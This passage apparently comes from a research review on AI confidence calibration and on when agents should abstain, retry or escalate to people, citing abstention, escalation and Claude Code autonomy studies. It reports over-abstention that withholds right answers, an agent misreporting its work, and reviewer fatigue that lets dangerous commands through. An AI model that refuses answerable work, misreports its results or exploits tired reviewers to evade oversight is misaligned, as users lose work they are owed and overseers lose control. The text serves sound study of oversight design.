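| Qwen-3-4B | 0.676 | 0.765 | 0.835 | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
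| Qwen-3-8B | 0.727 | 0.710 | 0.797 | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |

Training only on successes does less consistent harm than Yeom and colleagues suggest. STaR raised ECE substantially in just one of the six models, and AUROC fell in two and rose in four. The case for also learning from failures, as EpiCaR does, is stronger. EpiCaR had the highest AUROC for every model, and its accuracy was higher than STaR's for all but the smallest. Its ECE was lower than STaR's in four models and higher in two.

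On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems that the models hadn't trained on, EpiCaR again gave all six models a higher AUROC than STaR did, but gave four of them a worse ECE. Qwen-3-8B got 89% of these problems right but had an ECE of 0.364. Overconfidence can't account for more than about 0.11 of that, since only 11% of the answers were wrong, so the model must mostly have been far too doubtful. Adjusting its stated confidence to match its past accuracy could correct this, but would do little for the RLCR model that Lee and Lee tested on unfamiliar questions, because its AUROC there was barely above chance.

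## When should doubt make a system stop, retry or ask a person?

A system should hand a job over when its errors would cost more, on average, than the handover. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule of this kind for pattern-recognition systems that can reject a case instead of classifying it. Let p be the chance that the system is right, E the cost of an error and H the cost of a handover. Acting costs (1 − p)E on average, so the system should hand over when:

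(1 − p)E > H, or equivalently p < 1 − H/E

If an error costs 100 and a person's time costs 20, the system should act only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. The earlier threshold for quizzes that penalise wrong answers is a special case.

This assumes that the person always gets the job right. If the person also fails at one such job in ten, the expected loss from a handover is 20 + 10 = 30, and the system should act when its confidence is above 70%.

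The confidence figure only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an 80% threshold, where true chances of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

### What overconfidence costs

Suppose an agent states 85% confidence in a job that has a 35% chance of success. The agent goes ahead because 85% is above the threshold, and its expected loss is 65 instead of the 20 it would have lost by handing the job over. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were about this overconfident when they reviewed finished patches.

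DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that a constant bias in confidence has the same effect as moving the threshold. If an agent is always 15 points too confident, a threshold of 80% works like one of 65%. Subtracting 15 points from its stated confidence, or raising the threshold to 95%, corrects the bias.

Recalibration can't repair poor discrimination. Suppose an agent would succeed at 60 of 100 jobs, and its confidence divides them into a better half and a worse half. The table shows the lowest cost after perfect recalibration, with the same costs as before:

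| Success rate, better half | Success rate, worse half | AUROC | Best policy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.50 | Hand over everything | 2,000 |
| 75% | 45% | 0.66 | Hand over everything | 2,000 |
| 90% | 30% | 0.81 | Hand over the worse half | 1,500 |

Acting on every job would cost 4,000. Recalibration halves that loss, but in the first two rows it does so by handing every job to people. An AUROC of 0.66 saves nothing here because neither half reaches 80%. With perfect discrimination, the agent would hand over only the 40 failures, at a cost of 800.

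In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found the same limit in real models. They asked models to rate their confidence before and after solving each of 100 problems, then trained a small classifier to combine the two ratings. This reduced Gemma 4's ECE from about 0.5 to 0.044, lower than Gemini 3 Flash's 0.149. But the combined signal had an AUROC of only 0.70 for Gemma, compared with 0.83 for Gemini, so Gemini's would be more useful for deciding which answers to trust.

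### What each form of recourse needs from the signal

Handing over is only one possible response to doubt, and others need different information:

| Recourse | What the signal has to show | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck the work | An error is likely | Computation, and some risk of breaking right work |
| Backtrack to an earlier step | Where the reasoning went wrong | Loss of sound steps |
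| Sample more attempts | Which problems need them, and which attempt to keep | Computation |
| Search or use a tool | Missing information is the cause | Delay, and possibly misleading results |
| Ask the user | The request is unclear | The user's time and patience |
| Abstain | The chance of being right is below the threshold | A right answer withheld |
| Restart | This attempt is failing but a new one could succeed | A good attempt thrown away |
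| Escalate to a person | The expected cost of error exceeds the cost of a handover | The person's time |

A single percentage often can't show which response is best. If a model is 40% sure of someone's birthday, it should search if it never learned the date, or ask which person is meant if two people share the name. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), describes agents that first try to diagnose whether the problem is missing knowledge, limited ability or an ambiguous request. It also notes that most methods for deciding when to use a tool don't deal with errors in the tool's results.

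A signal can also be useful for comparing problems but unreliable for comparing attempts at the same problem. In Cao and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence had a standard deviation of 0.270 across problems, but typically only 0.048 across attempts at one problem. Choosing the most confident of four attempts gave 44% accuracy, the same as a single attempt. Sonnet's confidence could therefore help a system decide which problems to retry, but not which answer to keep.

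The best time to act also depends on when a system's confidence becomes informative. It made sense to restart the web-research agents described earlier after they finished, because their confidence was a poor guide until then.

### Diagnosing a doubtful attempt instead of discarding it

Systems that sample many attempts and take a majority vote can save computation by abandoning attempts that look doubtful. *Reflective Confidence* (Zeng, Yang and Wang, 2025) describes a system that tries to correct these attempts instead. It averages token-level confidence over a sliding window as the model writes. If the average falls below a threshold, the system pauses the model and gives it a prompt containing the problem, its reasoning so far, and an instruction to find and correct any flaw. The model then continues from the correction.

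They tested this with Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. For each problem, 16 attempts set the threshold and the system monitored 16 more:

| Response to low confidence | Accuracy | Tokens (millions) | Interrupted attempts that ended right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 16.7 | |
| Discard the attempt | 73.3% | 15.6 | |
| Rewrite from the last sentence | 76.7% | 16.5 | 35.4% |
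| Diagnose and correct | 83.3% | 18.0 | 65.8% |

Diagnosis solved 25 problems, compared with 22 for discarding and 23 for rewriting. These differences could easily be due to chance. The threshold was set so that about one attempt in ten should fall below it, or one or two of the monitored attempts per problem. Changing so few votes should alter the majority only when the vote is close.

The rescue rate of 65.8% is more encouraging, but Zeng and colleagues don't report how many of the interrupted attempts would have ended right without the interruption. They also didn't test asking for a diagnosis at random moments, which would show whether the confidence signal mattered. Some of the benefit may come from prompting the model to check, since the word "Wait" alone greatly improved self-correction in Tsui's experiments.

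The printed formula for confidence also seems to lack a minus sign. It averages the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which gives −0.7 when two tokens have 50% each and −2.3 when they have 99% and 1%, so the model would score higher when it was less sure.

### Do models follow stated costs?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether models hand decisions to a person at the right times when given the chance of being right. Eight models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or which of two films a viewer preferred. The prompt included a statistic, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. After predicting, the model chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person.

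When no costs were stated, the models escalated at very different levels of stated accuracy. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Llama 3.3 70B's fitted escalation rate stayed above half even at 100% accuracy. None of these policies is wrong in itself, because the best threshold depends on the costs. But replacing one model with another from the same family could greatly change how much work reaches people.

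The researchers then told two models that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, which puts the best threshold at 75%. The table shows how often each model made the cheaper choice:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning, no costs stated | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| More reasoning, costs stated | 78.8% | 87.1% |

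Both models did best when they were given the costs and allowed to reason about them. Fine-tuning Qwen on worked examples of the cost calculation raised its score to 100%, including on the film task, which was not part of the training.

This result is narrow because the prompt supplied the chance of being right. The model only had to compare that figure with a threshold, which a short program could also do. Without the figure, the fine-tuned model made up its own accuracy estimates and its score fell to about 84%.

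The researchers also inferred what accuracy each model assumed when it was given no accuracy figure, by comparing its escalation rate with its rates at known accuracies. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an assumed accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by up to 27 points on some toxic comments, so a single correction for all its work would fail.

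### Do models act on their own doubt?

Some evidence suggests that a model's confidence influences whether it answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured its confidence from token probabilities. They then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. A ten-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence. Confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or topic did.

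To test whether confidence affects how often Gemma 3 27B abstains, the researchers steered the model's activations towards high or low confidence. It abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high.

This evidence is weaker because the steering direction came from comparing questions where Gemma gave its best answer a much higher probability than the abstain option with questions where the difference was small. That direction may partly represent a tendency to abstain. If so, steering along it would change how often Gemma abstains even if its confidence stayed the same.

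The abstentions were also partly prompted. The researchers told the models that some questions might have no correct answer, although they all did, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". They also left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained only 4% of the time.

GPT-4o didn't use its confidence efficiently when it had the option to abstain. Its wrong answers fell from 363 to 134, but its right answers also fell, from 637 to 300, so accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for its confidence on similar questions, so a simple program that kept only GPT-4o's 434 most confident answers should have done far better.

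Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that the penalty for a wrong answer hardly affected whether models chose to answer. A right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. The ten models almost never abstained, even on the hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam. At penalties of ten points or more, GPT-5-mini's decisions matched the best policy for its own stated confidence only 26% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

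The researchers also applied Chow's rule outside the models, withholding any answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. All ten models still scored below the zero they would have earned by abstaining on every question. The rule can't prevent losses from wrong answers given with very high confidence, and Gemini's confidence averaged 89%.

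The results of both studies depend on how the prompt presented the choice. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, the models chose broadly rationally given their estimates of success, but those estimates were inflated. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also got models to abstain by announcing payoffs of one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and 0.4 for abstaining. Its prompts asked for a confidence figure and included principles such as not making assumptions without evidence.

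Under these payoffs, a model should answer only when it is more than 70% confident. GPT-5 mini withheld 44% of its answers to questions about obscure facts, although it had rarely abstained under the much harsher penalties in Wang and colleagues' study. The explicit reward for abstaining may explain the difference, since Zong and colleagues found that it had the strongest effect of any part of their prompt, but the two studies also used different questions.

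### The cost of abstaining too often

A model can avoid errors by refusing to answer, so researchers also need to count the right answers it withholds. Zong and colleagues measured this by asking for a best guess after every abstention. When told only to say "I don't know" if unsure, GPT-5 mini withheld 53% of the answers it would have got right, and Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of the questions. With the full I-CALM prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld 19% of its right answers and 64% of its wrong ones. An external threshold on its stated confidence did slightly better at the same answer rate, withholding 18% of the right answers and 66% of the wrong ones. On average across the three models, however, I-CALM did better than the threshold.

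Training a model to abstain can have the same side effect. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, tested an existing method, R-Tuning, on Llama-3-8B. On trivia questions unlike those used in training, the share the model answered correctly fell from 68.4% to 26.3%. Their own method rewards the model for marking an answer "sure" when at least half of ten sampled answers agree with it, and "unsure" otherwise. With this method, the share fell only to 61.7%.

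*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of earlier systems, distinguishes training the predictor and rejection rule together from training them one after the other. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in language models, with both answering the same share of questions. About 84% of the questions declined by a model trained to abstain were ones the original model would have got wrong, compared with about 85% for an external threshold based on semantic entropy. The trained model still made fewer errors overall, mainly because training had improved its answers.

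The researchers therefore trained models only to answer accurately, then used a probe and a threshold to decide which answers to withhold. The error rate among the remaining answers was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than with the best method for training models to abstain, though this approach did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. More importantly, an operator can change the threshold without retraining the model if wrong or withheld answers become more or less harmful.

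### Connecting confidence to reasoning effort

Cao and colleagues asked whether nine models reason for longer when they are less confident. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy, but not consistently with longer or shorter reasoning. They conclude that models don't use their confidence to control effort. This may be true, but a model could sensibly spend little effort both on easy problems and on problems it has no hope of solving, so we shouldn't expect effort always to rise as confidence falls.

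They built a harness, a program that controls how the model runs, to make the connection explicit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rates its confidence once before it starts on a problem and again after each attempt. The trained classifier decides whether to stop or try again, up to four attempts. On each new attempt, the model sees its earlier answers, its confidence ratings and the reasons for them, but not its earlier reasoning, because that could lead it to repeat its mistakes. If there are several attempts, a separate model call chooses between them without seeing the confidence ratings.

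Results on 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning were good:

| | Accuracy | Average attempts | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Critique and revise | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Four attempts, then combine | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Harness | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on problems with low first-attempt confidence, but fell from 67% to 64% on those with high confidence.

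It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the confidence signal. In a separate test on 100 problems, the harness scored 47.0%, while retrying at random with the same average number of attempts scored 45.7%. The 95% interval for the harness ran from 37% to 57%, so the difference is too small to show that using confidence to choose which problems to retry improved accuracy. Confidence did help decide when to stop. When the harness stopped after one attempt, its answer was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% for random stopping.

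### How often agents stop to ask

The best deployment data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed about 500,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic, which read the figures from Anthropic's chart.

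Claude's stops are only partly a sign of doubt. In the study, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% were to clarify a vague request, and others were to get missing passwords or permissions. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Testing this would require comparing how often tasks fail with and without a question, a comparison the study doesn't include. The data covers only late 2025 and early 2026, and today's agents may behave differently.

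Users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they may still be watching the work even when they don't approve each step.

### False alarms and tired reviewers

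Chow's rule can fail badly if the system hands over by asking a person to approve work they barely read. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

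If a reviewer catches only a share d of errors, a review is worth its cost H only when:

d(1 − p)E > H

For the job with a 35% chance of success, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors prevents an average loss of 0.136 × 65, or about 9. If the review costs 20, the system would do better to skip it. A quick glance costs much less and may still be worthwhile, but it will miss most errors.

False alarms therefore do more than waste time, because a long series of needless requests can make reviewers miss an important one. An alarm that is usually wrong can do more harm than good, as can an error monitor whose precision is below break-even. People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to approve single actions. Plans also give people more to disagree with, so this doesn't prove that they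 review plans more carefully.

### Triggers that don't depend on confidence

When an error would be very costly, Chow's rule requires more certainty than anyone can practically check. If an error costs 10,000 and handing the job to a person costs 20, the system should act only when its chance of success is above 99.8%. Confirming a success rate that high would take about 1,500 comparable jobs in a row without a failure. It is safer to require a person's approval for such actions, however confident the agent is.

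This also protects against failures that a confidence figure would not reveal, such as an agent that is sure of a false belief or deliberately misreports its work. Reversibility helps gauge the stakes, because an error that can be quickly noticed and undone usually does little harm. Anthropic now uses a trigger of this kind in Claude Code, where a separate classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers.

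Such a rule doesn't have to interrupt people often. In its earlier study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of its customers' agent actions were irreversible. The estimate is rough because Claude judged each action only from that action's context. But an agent that sends customer emails all day would trigger the rule constantly.

A trigger based on reversibility will also miss many ordinary mistakes. An agent can put a false figure in a report using only actions that are easy to undo, but the figure can cause harm once somebody relies on it. To catch the error before then, the system still needs a confidence signal that separates right work from wrong, or a person who checks the figure.
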